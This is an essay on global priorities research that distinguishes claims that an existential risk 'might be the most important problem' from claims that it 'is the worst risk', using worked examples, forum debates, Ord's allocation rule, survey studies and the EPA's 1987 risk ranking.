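# "Might be the most important problem" and "is the worst risk": how to compare global problems

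## What each claim says and what would make it true

Global priorities research studies how people with limited money and time should choose among the world's problems, such as malaria, factory farming, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and the dangers of advanced AI. Much of the debate concerns existential risk, the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), gives the usual reason for this interest: on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such risk is worth an enormous amount.

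People who argue for more work on one of these dangers often start by saying that it might be the most important problem to work on, then a few sentences later defend the claim that it is the worst risk humanity faces. Critics also confuse the two claims when they treat an argument against the second as a refutation of the first. For example, showing that nuclear war is a larger danger than AI does not refute the view that work on AI risk might be the best use of the next million dollars.

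The claims differ in how certain they are and in what they compare. "Might be" means the evidence leaves the possibility open, while "is" presents it as fact. The most important problem to work on is the one where extra effort would achieve the most, while the worst risk is the largest danger, whether or not anyone can do anything about it. These differences are independent, so "AI might be the worst risk" is a cautious claim about the size of a danger, and "Pandemic prevention is the most important problem" is a bold claim about what effort would achieve.

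### The terms

Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction doesn't work. The philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early. A permanent worldwide tyranny could also count, even with everyone still alive. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a nuclear war that kills everybody is an existential catastrophe, but one that kills 99% of people is not if civilisation recovers.

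A claim that something is "the worst risk" is true if it is larger than every other existential risk over a stated period. The answer can change with the period. Eevee (2022) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?* One member named nuclear war for the next one to three years, AI for years four to 20, either AI or man-made pandemics for years 21 to 50, and after that some risk that nobody has thought of yet. These were one person's guesses, but nobody can check a claim about "the worst risk" unless it states a period.

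The answer also depends on how people divide up the dangers. Another forum member observed that war between great powers usually counts as a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes likelier. They added that one could define society's failure to take existential risks seriously enough as a risk factor as large as all those risks combined. So anyone who names a worst risk has to say which risks they compared.

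For someone deciding what to do, the most important problem is the one where an extra unit of effort does the most good. Many people use the phrase to mean the problem that does the most harm, and I suspect this ambiguity causes more of the confusion than any other.

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, uses "pressing" in the marginal sense. With its list of pressing problems, it tries to find where one additional person would have the greatest impact, given how society already divides its effort. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) reports that the charity added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top of the list. Only a handful of people work on that problem, which makes it more pressing in the marginal sense.

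Five more terms do most of the work in these comparisons.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves none, its expected value is 100 lives.

Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or work, given what people already contribute. If astronomers have found 90 of 100 dangerous asteroids, another telescope can find at most ten more, however terrible an impact would be.

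Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. According to 80,000 Hours, around 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage, so a complete solution would prevent about that many deaths a year.

Tractability, sometimes called solvability, is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* gives an example in which doubling the resources might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100%, but solve only another 1% of a slow one.

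Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra unit of resources would increase a field's total resources. A million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends 10 million a year, and a 0.01% increase for one that spends 10 billion.

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the marginal value of work on it. *A framework for comparing global problems* lists personal fit alongside these factors, because a virologist and a diplomat will achieve different things on the same problem.

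### Five claims and the evidence for each

Several claims are stronger than "this is dangerous" but weaker than "this is the worst danger there is," and people rarely distinguish them. Let X be any problem.

- "X is a serious risk." This is true if the chance of an existential catastrophe from X is large enough to deserve attention. Its defender needs a plausible route from X to the catastrophe and some reason to think the chance is not tiny. No other problem has to come into it.
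- "X might be the most important problem." This is true if the evidence leaves a real chance that extra effort does more good on X than anywhere else. Its defender needs a rough idea of the size of X, no proof that work on X is hopeless, and a good enough look at the rivals to see that none of them is clearly better.
- "X is probably the most important problem." Here the chance has to exceed one half. That takes a comparison with every serious rival at the margin, and estimates tight enough for X to come out ahead more often than not.
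- "Extra work on X has the highest expected value." This takes numbers, or at least ranges, for how much good the next unit of effort might do on X and on its rivals, and how likely each result is. A small chance of a very large gain can be enough.
- "X is the worst risk." This takes an estimate of X and of every other existential risk over the same period. It takes no evidence at all about money, or about whether anything can be done.

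Someone can say without contradiction that engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war each might be the most important problem. If "might" means a chance of at least 10%, no more than ten problems can qualify, because only one can be the most important and the chances cannot add up to more than 100%. If "might" means only "not certainly false", nearly every problem qualifies and the claim is useless. People who say a problem "might be the most important" should therefore say roughly what chance they mean.

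At most one problem can be the worst risk, and at most one can be "probably the most important", since that requires a chance above 50%. Quite possibly no problem meets that threshold, because with six strong candidates the leading one may have only a 30% chance.

Extra work on a problem can have the highest expected value even if that problem has no chance of being the most important. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world. In one, extra work on Y does 9 units of good and extra work on Z does none. In the other, these values are reversed. Extra work on X does 5 units of good in both. The expected values are 5 for X and 4.5 each for Y and Z, so a donor who can't find out which state is real should choose X, even though X is certainly not the most important problem. A person can therefore be right to work on one problem while admitting that work on another would do more good,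 if nobody can tell which one.

A problem can also be the most important without being a serious risk. A small danger that costs almost nothing to remove may offer more safety per dollar than a large one that spending barely reduces.

### The sense in which "might be" is weaker

In logic, one claim is weaker than another if the other entails it. "X is probably the most important problem" entails "X might be the most important problem", but "X is the worst risk" does not. Suppose astronomers established that a nearby star had a one-in-ten chance of killing all life on Earth this century, and that nothing we could build would help. That star might well be the worst risk, but it could not be the most important problem, because we would know that the next billion dollars spent on it would achieve nothing.

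Showing that X might be the most important problem ordinarily takes less evidence than showing that X is the worst risk. It requires only that no rival clearly beats X, whereas the worst-risk claim requires showing that every other risk is smaller. Ignorance therefore weakens the worst-risk claim but, up to a point, not the "might be" claim. If X is the worst risk and nobody knows whether anything can be done about it, X might still be the most important problem. Only good evidence that effort on X is futile, or that it does more good elsewhere, rules that out.

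A critic can cast doubt on "X is the worst risk" by naming one other risk that may be just as large. Refuting "X might be the most important problem" is harder, because the critic has to be confident that X is tiny, that work on it is hopeless, or that some other problem offers more for the same money.

The claim that X might be the most important problem involves evidence about what effort can do, which the claim that X is the worst risk does not. It also involves comparing X with a wider range of problems, including malaria and factory farming, which are not existential risks. Because the "might be" claim takes less evidence to support, it also justifies less. It is a good reason to look into X, and perhaps to have some people working on it, but not enough reason for a donor to move money from Y to X.

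### A worked example

Suppose researchers agree that risk B is 2%: there is a 2% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century. Risk A is much less well understood. There is a 20% chance that a full investigation would put it at 30%, and an 80% chance that it would put it at 0.1%. The expected size of A is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 6% + 0.08% = 6.08%.

So A is three times as large as B in expectation, and probably much smaller than B in fact.

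Now suppose that the next billion dollars would remove a hundredth of A or a twentieth of B.

| | If A is 30% (chance 20%) | If A is 0.1% (chance 80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of A | 30% | 0.1% | 6.08% |
| Size of B | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk removed by a billion on A | 0.3 points | 0.001 points | 0.0608 points |
| Risk removed by a billion on B | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

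A has the larger expected size, but the billion is better spent on B, where it would remove an expected 0.1 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.0608 for A. A is still a serious risk, and it might be the most important problem, because there is a 20% chance that the billion would remove three times as much risk from A as from B. But A is probably neither the most important problem nor the worst risk, and extra work on it does not have the highest expected value.

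A small change in the figures would make A the better buy. If the billion removed a fiftieth of A, the expected reduction would be 0.1216 points, and the break-even point is about one part in 61. The sizes of the two risks would be the same as before, and A would still have only a one in five chance of being the most important problem. A donor would therefore be right to choose A while thinking there is an 80% chance that B is both the larger danger and the better place for the money.

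Finding out how large A's risk is would also be useful. Suppose the billion again removes a hundredth of A's risk, and a free study could establish the size of that risk before anyone spent the money. The donor would fund A if the risk turned out to be 30% and B otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 points, which is 0.04 points more than funding B without the study.

Spending also changes the ranking. If the second billion spent on B removed only 0.05 points, half as much as the first, A would be the better place for it. This is why 80,000 Hours can say its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice. Spending would change a ranking of risks by size only by reducing the risks.

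The example assumes that a billion dollars removes the same share of A however large A turns out to be. This may not hold in real cases, since A might be large precisely because nobody knows how to control it. If the billion removed only a three-hundredth of A in the 30% case, it would reduce A by 0.1 percentage points, no more than the same money would reduce B. A would then have no chance of being the better use of the money, and even the claim that it might be the most important problem would be false.

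### The dispute of 2010

An argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, shows how people mix up these claims. It was about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a member called XiXiDu had asked how an outsider should judge the institute's case. XiXiDu could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell how much confidence it deserved.

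On 17 August 2010 another member replied with *Other Existential Risks*, which first tried to establish what the institute was claiming. On this member's reading, the institute held that the best way, at the margin, for an organisation with its resources to prevent existential catastrophe was to promote research on "friendly" AI (AI that would be safe and good for humanity), oppose unsafe AI and encourage rational thought. It also held that donating to the institute was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. Both claims are about what an additional dollar would achieve, not whether AI is the worst risk.

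The critic therefore asked for the right kind of evidence: a quantitative comparison between the effects of work on AI and the effects of work on other existential risks. As far as the critic knew, the institute had published no such thing. The verdict was that it could credibly claim that AI was the best focus but could not credibly claim it with confidence, which comes very close to granting "might be the most important" and refusing "is". The critic's own preference was to gather more information about all the risks before concentrating on one. (In a note of 2014 the critic added that the institute had changed a great deal and that the criticisms no longer applied to it.)

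The post's author conceded that AI would be the best focus if superhuman AI was likely within one to ten decades, as the institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky believed. That doesn't follow, because even if a danger is near and large, the next dollar may still do little about it. The author recognized this elsewhere in the post, warning that an issue may attract little attention because people know that nothing can be done about it.

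One commenter replied that even if unfriendly AI was not the biggest existential risk, so little was being invested in it that it might be the best use of extra time or money. The argument needed this distinction between the size of a risk and the value of more work on it. The commenter also thought AI was by far the biggest risk, so this was a fallback position. The fallback is sound, but it only supports a "might". Low spending makes a problem a better use of resources if effort works, and the critic's warning about hopeless causes had put that in doubt.

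In another reply, Carl Shulman gave a reason to doubt the warning. He argued that most effort against existential risks is a by-product of effort against smaller disasters. Governments pay for defences against disease because ordinary epidemics kill people, and those defences may also help against one that could wipe out humanity. If he is right, a danger with no familiar, milder version could attract little money for that reason alone, and the lack of money would be poor evidence that the problem is hopeless.

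Another exchange was about whether anyone could supply the comparison the critic wanted. One member proposed ranking the risks by the probability that each causes an existential disaster, the total resources already going to it, and how much a 1% increase in those resources would proportionally reduce it. A sceptic replied that, except for asteroid impacts, such numbers were made up. The proposer kept asking how people were supposed to decide without them, since doing nothing is also a decision. The sceptic's objection seriously weakens the claim that "extra work on AI has the highest expected value", which depends on the numbers. It weakens "AI might be the most important problem" much less. But if people knew as little as the sceptic thought, a great many problems might be the most important, and a donor would learn very little from hearing that AI might be.

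Asteroids came up in the thread as a danger of the opposite kind. The critic thought they were nowhere near the top of the list of things that might go wrong, but worth a look because they might be "cheap to dispense with". A friend studying applied physics had suggested that it might cost 100 million dollars or less, though this is a second-hand guess, and the critic noted that Shulman doubted the work was cost-effective. Still, the low cost of removing a danger can help show that it is the most important problem, but not that it is the worst risk.

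Another commenter said that the institute's introductory page was like those of most charities: it argued that there was a problem and that the institute was doing something about it, but gave no reason to think that money would do more there than elsewhere. Such an argument can establish that X is a serious risk, but not any of the comparative claims.

### What people have actually claimed

The best-known public statement on AI risk is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its many signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It calls for the world to make it "a global priority" to keep AI from wiping out humanity, and it groups this danger with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. It does not say which of these risks is largest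 or where extra work would do the most good. The statement goes a little further than "AI is a serious risk", since it calls for priority, but not as far as "AI might be the most important problem".

The publicity around the statement was less careful. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a comparison of size, and the text called it one of the world's most important problems. Signatories had agreed to neither phrase. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. That purpose was a good reason to leave out a ranking on which signatories might disagree.

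Survey answers suggest that people do separate priority from probability. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They asked whether people agreed with the 2023 sentence, quoted word for word, and how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both the before and after surveys agreed with the sentence, and 57% put the probability at 40% or higher. At least 36% therefore wanted global priority for a risk they put below 40%. The audience at a talk on AI and extinction does not represent the public. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates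 agreed. None of the answers shows whether a respondent thought AI was a larger risk than nuclear war.

In 2013 Barack Obama called climate change "the global threat of our time". The word "the" makes this sound much more like a worst-risk claim, though a politician may not have chosen it that carefully. 80,000 Hours, which quotes him, disputes the common view that climate change is the most pressing existential risk. It argues that climate change is unlikely to end civilisation, which bears on whether climate change is the worst risk. It also argues that the problem already gets far more money than engineered pandemics do, but this bears only on where the next dollar should go.

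Some people think one risk is larger but prefer to work on another. A commenter on the LessWrong post *against “AI risk”* reported that Bill Gates thought AI a larger existential risk than biological threats but preferred to work on biology, because he considered it more tractable and the larger source of catastrophe in the medium term. The report is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Gates believed, but the position is coherent.

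In the 2022 forum discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different kind of claim, about the value of extra work on a risk rather than the risk's size. Eevee had complained that there were arguments that AI posed a big existential risk but none that it posed the biggest. Shah replied that he had no strong view on which risk was largest, because he hadn't thought much about the others. He still considered AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, the most impactful existential risk to work on, leaving personal fit aside. His reasons were that the risk was at least comparable to others, that it might have a single technical solution, and that very few people worked on it. Eevee's complaint, even if entirely correct, does not count against his claim. Shah's second reason is the weak one, and he acknowledged that there were also grounds for expecting the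 problem to be hard to make progress on.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* makes the most ambitious claim in this group, that the challenges of advanced AI are "the most pressing problems facing humanity today". The charity bases this on their scale and urgency, the chances of making progress and the small number of people working on them, so the claim is about the value of extra effort. It is best read as a claim about expected value, since the charity says elsewhere that it is open to problems where nobody can be sure that work has much effect. The charity also says it is "pretty sure" its ordering of problems is wrong in some ways. The claim covers a cluster of challenges, which makes it easier to defend than a claim about any one of them. The title, though, refers to the world's biggest problems, so someone who read only the title would think the claim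 was about size.

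## The case for putting the largest risk first

Someone who accepts that the worst risk may not be the most important problem may still think it is the best place to start. The simplest reason is that a danger's size limits how much any work on it can achieve. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century and another has a 0.1% chance. Eliminating the smaller one lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and so does removing a hundredth of the larger one. A donor who knows only the sizes can therefore set aside many small dangers, unless the large ones are almost impossible to reduce.

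Size may also be easier to estimate than tractability. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters and tracking nearby asteroids. Nobody has a similar record of how much safer a million dollars of arms-control advocacy makes the world, because that would require comparing the world with and without the spending.

This second reason is weakest for the dangers at the top of the list. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as writing that risks vary so much in size that it is extremely important to work on the right ones, but that the top few are among the least well understood. Rough estimates can still be enough. Ord estimates the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million and the risk from AI at one in ten, so AI would remain the larger risk even if each estimate were off by a factor of ten. For the same spending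 to reduce risk more through asteroid work, it would have to remove a share of the asteroid risk more than 100,000 times as large as the share it would remove of the AI risk. But if two risks differ by a factor of three, a modest difference in tractability can make the smaller one the better use of money.

### Shares in proportion to risk

Ord gives a more careful version of the view in *The Precipice* (2020). When several risks are equally tractable, or nobody has any idea which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to what each contributes to the total risk. If three risks contribute 6, 3 and 1 percentage points and the world has $10 million to spend, they should get $6 million, $3 million and $1 million, so 40% of the money goes to risks other than the largest.

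Diminishing returns explain why the worst risk doesn't get everything. One way to derive the rule starts from a model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The model assumes that total spending solves a problem once it reaches some threshold, and does nothing before that. Nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten, only that it lies somewhere between x and y dollars, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that spending z dollars solves the problem is then

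ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If the threshold lies between $1 million and $1 billion, each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

The same reasoning applies to several existential risks with equally wide ranges of possible difficulty. If z has already been spent on a risk of size r, the next dollar removes an expected amount of risk proportional to r/z. If r/z is higher for one risk than for another, moving a dollar to the first from the second makes humanity safer. Moving money stops helping only when r/z is the same for every risk, which means spending is proportional to risk.

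The shares in this derivation also change easily. Some problems may be unsolvable however much is spent on them, so the model's author suggests multiplying the value of work on a problem by the chance that the problem can be solved. If the 6-point risk is half as likely to be solvable as the other two, its weight falls to 3, and it should get the same share as a risk half its size.

Having "no idea which is more tractable" is also a demanding condition, and people who met it might do better to spend some of the money on finding out. In *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, critics of the book asked whether the ideal portfolio should put substantial resources into learning how to make the risks more tractable. Ord's rule allocates nothing to this, although one could add a share for it without giving up the rest of the rule.

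The rule describes what the whole world should spend, so an individual donor who follows it may need to fund a risk other than the largest. If other people have already put $6 million into the 6-point risk and only $500,000 into the 3-point risk, the next dollar does six times as much good on the smaller one. Ord thinks individuals and small groups will probably do best by "putting [their] efforts into a single risk", but that risk need not be the largest.

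### Why survival chances multiply

There is a further reason to favour large risks. To survive the century, humanity has to survive every existential risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate chances. With two risks, and survival chances s₁ and s₂,

total survival = s₁ × s₂.

Raising s₁ by a small amount x raises the total chance of survival, s₁ × s₂, by x × s₂, and raising s₂ by x raises it by x × s₁. The gain is therefore larger from reducing the risk that humanity is less likely to survive. If the survival chances are 80% and 99%, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 to the total, while cutting the smaller risk by one point adds 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0080. The first gain is about 24% larger because there is a 20% chance that the larger risk kills everybody and wastes any protection against the smaller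 one, but only a 1% chance that the smaller risk wastes protection against the larger one.

The advantage of reducing the largest risk first can be enormous when survival is unlikely. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% chance by five points, to 9%, brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6%. Raising the 40% chance by forty points, to 80%, brings it to only 3.2%.

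Ord suggests in a note to his book that a given amount of effort may change the odds of a catastrophe by about the same factor whatever those odds are. Suppose some work cuts the odds of either of two catastrophes by 1%. It lowers a 20% risk by about 0.16 percentage points and a 1% risk by about 0.01. After allowing for the chance of dying from the other risk, reducing the 20% risk raises the total chance of survival about 20 times as much as reducing the 1% risk, which matches the ratio of their sizes. If Ord's suggestion is right, the largest risk is always the best target for a given piece of work. But the suggestion assumes that large and small risks respond equally well to effort, which is the point in dispute.

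### How people divide the money

Elga and his co-authors also tested whether people see the effect of multiplication. They asked American adults, recruited online, to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Participants saw each disaster's probability and how far spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Each person worked through six problems from a set of 120.

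Elga and colleagues define a risk's "complacency" as the chance of surviving it divided by how much a unit of money would raise that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency. Spending on that risk raises its complacency, and once it matches the next lowest, further money should go to both.

Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one risk and a 50% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either would raise that chance by 40 percentage points. The best split puts 62.5% of the money on the first risk and 37.5% on the second, which raises the chance of surviving each to 65% and the chance of surviving both to 42.25%. Putting everything on the larger risk gives only a 40% chance of surviving both, so it can be a mistake to give that risk the whole budget even under assumptions that favour it.

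In the first experiment, 783 of 1,199 recruits finished and passed an attention check. They spread the money more evenly than they should have. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (everything on one risk) to about 1.10 (equal shares), the best answers averaged 0.83 and the participants' answers averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to risks that money would reduce a lot, as they should, but they didn't give enough to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. A formula fitted to their choices put a weight of 0.97 on the chance of survival, compared with 3.63 when fitted to the best answers. The weights on responsiveness to money were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98.

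To test whether the wording was to blame, the researchers gave the same problems to new participants but described the money as raising the chance of survival instead of lowering the chance of disaster. One group of 797 saw only the survival chances. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance, so they didn't have to work it out. Neither change helped. Of the people who saw the factors, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

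So people seem to underrate the case for working on the larger risk, at least in this task. The participants were members of the public rather than officials, and the researchers acknowledge that the steady returns in their problems are unrealistic. The study also measured how far people's allocations were from the best one, which can exaggerate the harm done by a poor split. In the example with survival chances of 40% and 50%, an even split gives a 42% chance of surviving both risks, a quarter of a percentage point below the best result.

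A commenter raised a more serious objection when Elga presented the work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter calculated that the three disasters in the paper's illustration leave humanity with less than a 0.1% chance of survival, and thought that actual existential risks are so small that one can add up the reductions and buy whichever is cheapest. Elga agreed that multiplication makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. The commenter replied that risks of 10% were already small enough. Elga then calculated that reducing the larger risk has a 24% advantage when the survival chances are 80% and 99%, but a 10% advantage when they are 90% and 99%. He accepted that the difference is modest for risks below 10%.

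An advantage of 10% or 24% can break a tie, but it disappears if a one-point reduction in the larger risk costs that much more. One risk can easily cost twice as much to reduce as another, so multiplication should rarely determine which to put first unless one of the risks is very large.

### When catastrophe is close to certain

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. In a companion page, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares explains why they put this risk ahead of other concerns about AI. They regard job loss and AI-assisted bioterrorism as real issues, but think that work on them does little to reduce the danger from superintelligence because the solutions are so different. They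 also think there may be too little time to start with familiar dangers and lead people gradually to the unfamiliar one.

For them, the worst risk is also the top priority. The page gives no probability, so suppose for illustration that humanity has a 5% chance of surviving superintelligence and a 98% chance of surviving everything else. Raising the first chance by one percentage point adds 0.98 points to the overall chance of survival, while raising the second by one point adds only 0.05. Reducing the AI risk by a point therefore helps nearly 20 times as much as reducing the other risks combined by a point. The forum objection doesn't apply here because it assumed that every risk was small.

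Work on AI could still be the wrong choice if the risk is very hard to reduce. If a sum of money would cut the other risks by one point, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.05 points. If the same money would cut the AI risk by only a tenth of a point, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.098 points, so AI would still be the better choice. If it would cut the AI risk by only a hundredth of a point, the gain would be 0.0098 points, and the other risks would be the better choice. On these numbers, the worst risk is also the top priority as long as a point off the AI risk costs less than about 20 times as much as a point off the others. A very high AI risk lowers the value of other work, which only helps if humanity survives AI, but it doesn't make work on AI valuable if that work can't reduce the risk.

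The largest risks may also be the hardest to reduce. If catastrophe is likely because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and companies are racing to build one, it is hard to prevent for the same reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they want governments to stop the race, rather than trying to make superintelligence safe in time. They are nearly certain of catastrophe if somebody builds a superintelligence, but the overall risk also depends on how likely somebody is to build one. If that chance is 80% and the chance of catastrophe afterwards is 95%, the overall risk is 76%, and cutting the chance of building one by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.95 points.

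Whether effort can achieve that is a political question, and the evidence on the page is thin. Soares reports that elected officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk of lesser dangers, and that one official was more worried than the people who had come to warn him about terrorists. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they come from people who agreed to meet him. The page also says that sympathetic officials can't solve the problem unless far more of their colleagues, in America and abroad, join them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a case for tractability as well as size. Their conclusion needs both, although people who already accept their probabilities need only a little tractability to accept it.

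### The EPA's ranking of 1987

Governments have tried setting priorities by the size of the risk. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which a task force of 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk they posed. *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (Konisky 2001) describes this as the first time a federal agency had explicitly compared the risks of environmental harms. The task force found that the EPA worked hard on hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the task force ranked as medium or low risks, and did relatively little about indoor radon and global warming, which it ranked high. The agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' estimates.

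This is the best practical argument for ranking by size. Without the list, the agency might not have noticed how much of its effort went to dangers its own staff considered minor. But a mismatch between effort and danger doesn't prove that money is being wasted. The task force ranked "residual" risk, the risk that remains under existing controls. If an agency spends heavily on a hazard and succeeds, the hazard will show up as high effort and low risk, and cutting the budget could bring it back. Residual risk is the right measure for deciding where to add money, but not for deciding what to cut. The task force also deliberately ignored how hard or expensive each risk would be to control.

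Konisky reports that the ranking did not lead the EPA to move its resources immediately. The method still spread, and by 2001 all ten of the agency's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed their own rankings. No two used exactly the same list of problems, and the differences affected the results. For example, the EPA had divided outdoor air pollution into three groups of pollutants, while Vermont treated it as one problem. Under a "worst first" rule, a problem can lose its priority just because somebody splits it into three. Ord's proportional shares avoid this, since the three parts together receive what the whole would have received.

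By 1990 the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, had moved away from ranking risks by size alone. In *Reducing Risk* it advised the agency to focus on the opportunities for the greatest risk reduction. This advice took tractability into account, but the ranking of risks remained central and drew considerable opposition. Supporters and critics met at a 1992 conference organised by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, and their papers appeared in 1994 as *Worst Things First?*, edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding.

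The critics proposed other ways to set priorities. The biologist Barry Commoner wanted to prevent pollution by changing how industry makes things, instead of ranking pollutants and controlling them one at a time. Nicholas Ashford, a technology policy scholar at MIT, wanted regulators to look for opportunities to push firms to develop cleaner technology. Mary O'Brien, an environmental scientist, proposed comparing the available solutions rather than the problems. The sociologist Robert Bullard argued that the government should protect the communities that bear the most pollution, often poor and black ones, whose exposure can be hidden in a national total.

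Commoner, Ashford and O'Brien found a real weakness in ranking. A change to one industrial process might remove a dozen pollutants, none of which ranks high enough to attract attention alone. People will miss that change if they work down a list of problems instead of a list of solutions. A defender of ranking can reply that people need some idea of where to look for solutions, and that large risks are a sensible place to start. This is reasonable, but it makes the ranking a guide to research and leaves open how to spend the money. Bullard's objection concerns who suffers, rather than how to reduce the total harm. It matters a great deal for air pollution and much less for extinction, which would kill everyone.

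Ranking risks by size without asking about tractability is still common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about how severe various AI risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who should be responsible for addressing them. It did not ask which remedies would work or how tractable each risk was, as the paper notes. The results also suggest that size can be hard to judge. Typical scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

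### Lists and overlapping remedies

Even a list that includes tractability can mislead. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compared two common ways of spending a risk-reduction budget. One is to choose the set of measures that does the most good as a whole, and the other is to score each measure separately and work down the list until the money runs out. Cox showed that the two can conflict when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated, so that they tend to succeed or fail together. He argued that the scoring systems used in counterterrorism, environmental management and business ignore these correlations, and so generally produce worse recommendations than methods that choose measures as a set.

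Suppose a government can afford two of three defences against the same pandemic, and any one that works will stop it. Vaccines A and B use the same new technology, which has a 50% chance of working, so either both work or both fail. Drug C has an independent 40% chance. Ranking the defences by their chance of working puts A and B at the top, but buying both gives only a 50% chance of stopping the pandemic, while buying A and C gives 70%.

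Defenders of putting the largest risk first can reply that Cox's result is about measures, so they can still rank the dangers by size and choose the measures against each danger as a portfolio. Correlation also matters less when the measures deal with separate small risks, because the reductions then roughly add up and their expected total is the same whether or not they are correlated. A donor who cares only about that total can go down the list. Where measures overlap, one can rescore the remaining options after each purchase. Once the government has bought A, vaccine B adds nothing and drug C adds 20 points, so the revised list correctly puts C ahead of B.

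Scoring again doesn't always work, though. A telescope that finds dangerous asteroids and a spacecraft that can deflect them may each be useless alone and very valuable together, and someone who considers one purchase at a time would never start on either. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers several complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. This would deal with both this problem and the mistakes their participants made. Someone who would put the largest risk first can accept that, and argue that the best of those budgets will usually give that risk the most money. But to show this, they would have to estimate what the money achieves, and their view was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such estimates.

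## The case for going where extra effort does most good

Anyone who has to estimate what money achieves might as well start with that estimate. On this view, money and work should go wherever the next dollar or year of work does the most good, even if the problem is small.

People rarely know how much good an extra dollar would do, so supporters of this view split the estimate into scale, tractability and neglectedness, which may be easier to judge.

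### A checklist that became an equation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this approach gradually from about 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, he compared causes using the three factors, which he called importance, tractability and uncrowdedness.

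In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the checklist into an equation. He was mainly interested in how to value research when nobody knows how hard it will be, and he presented the link to the three factors as an analogy with his own model. 80,000 Hours published a version in 2016 and soon rewrote it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the new version replaced a qualitative score for solvability with the measure based on doubling resources.

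The three factors are ratios:

scale = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of the work.

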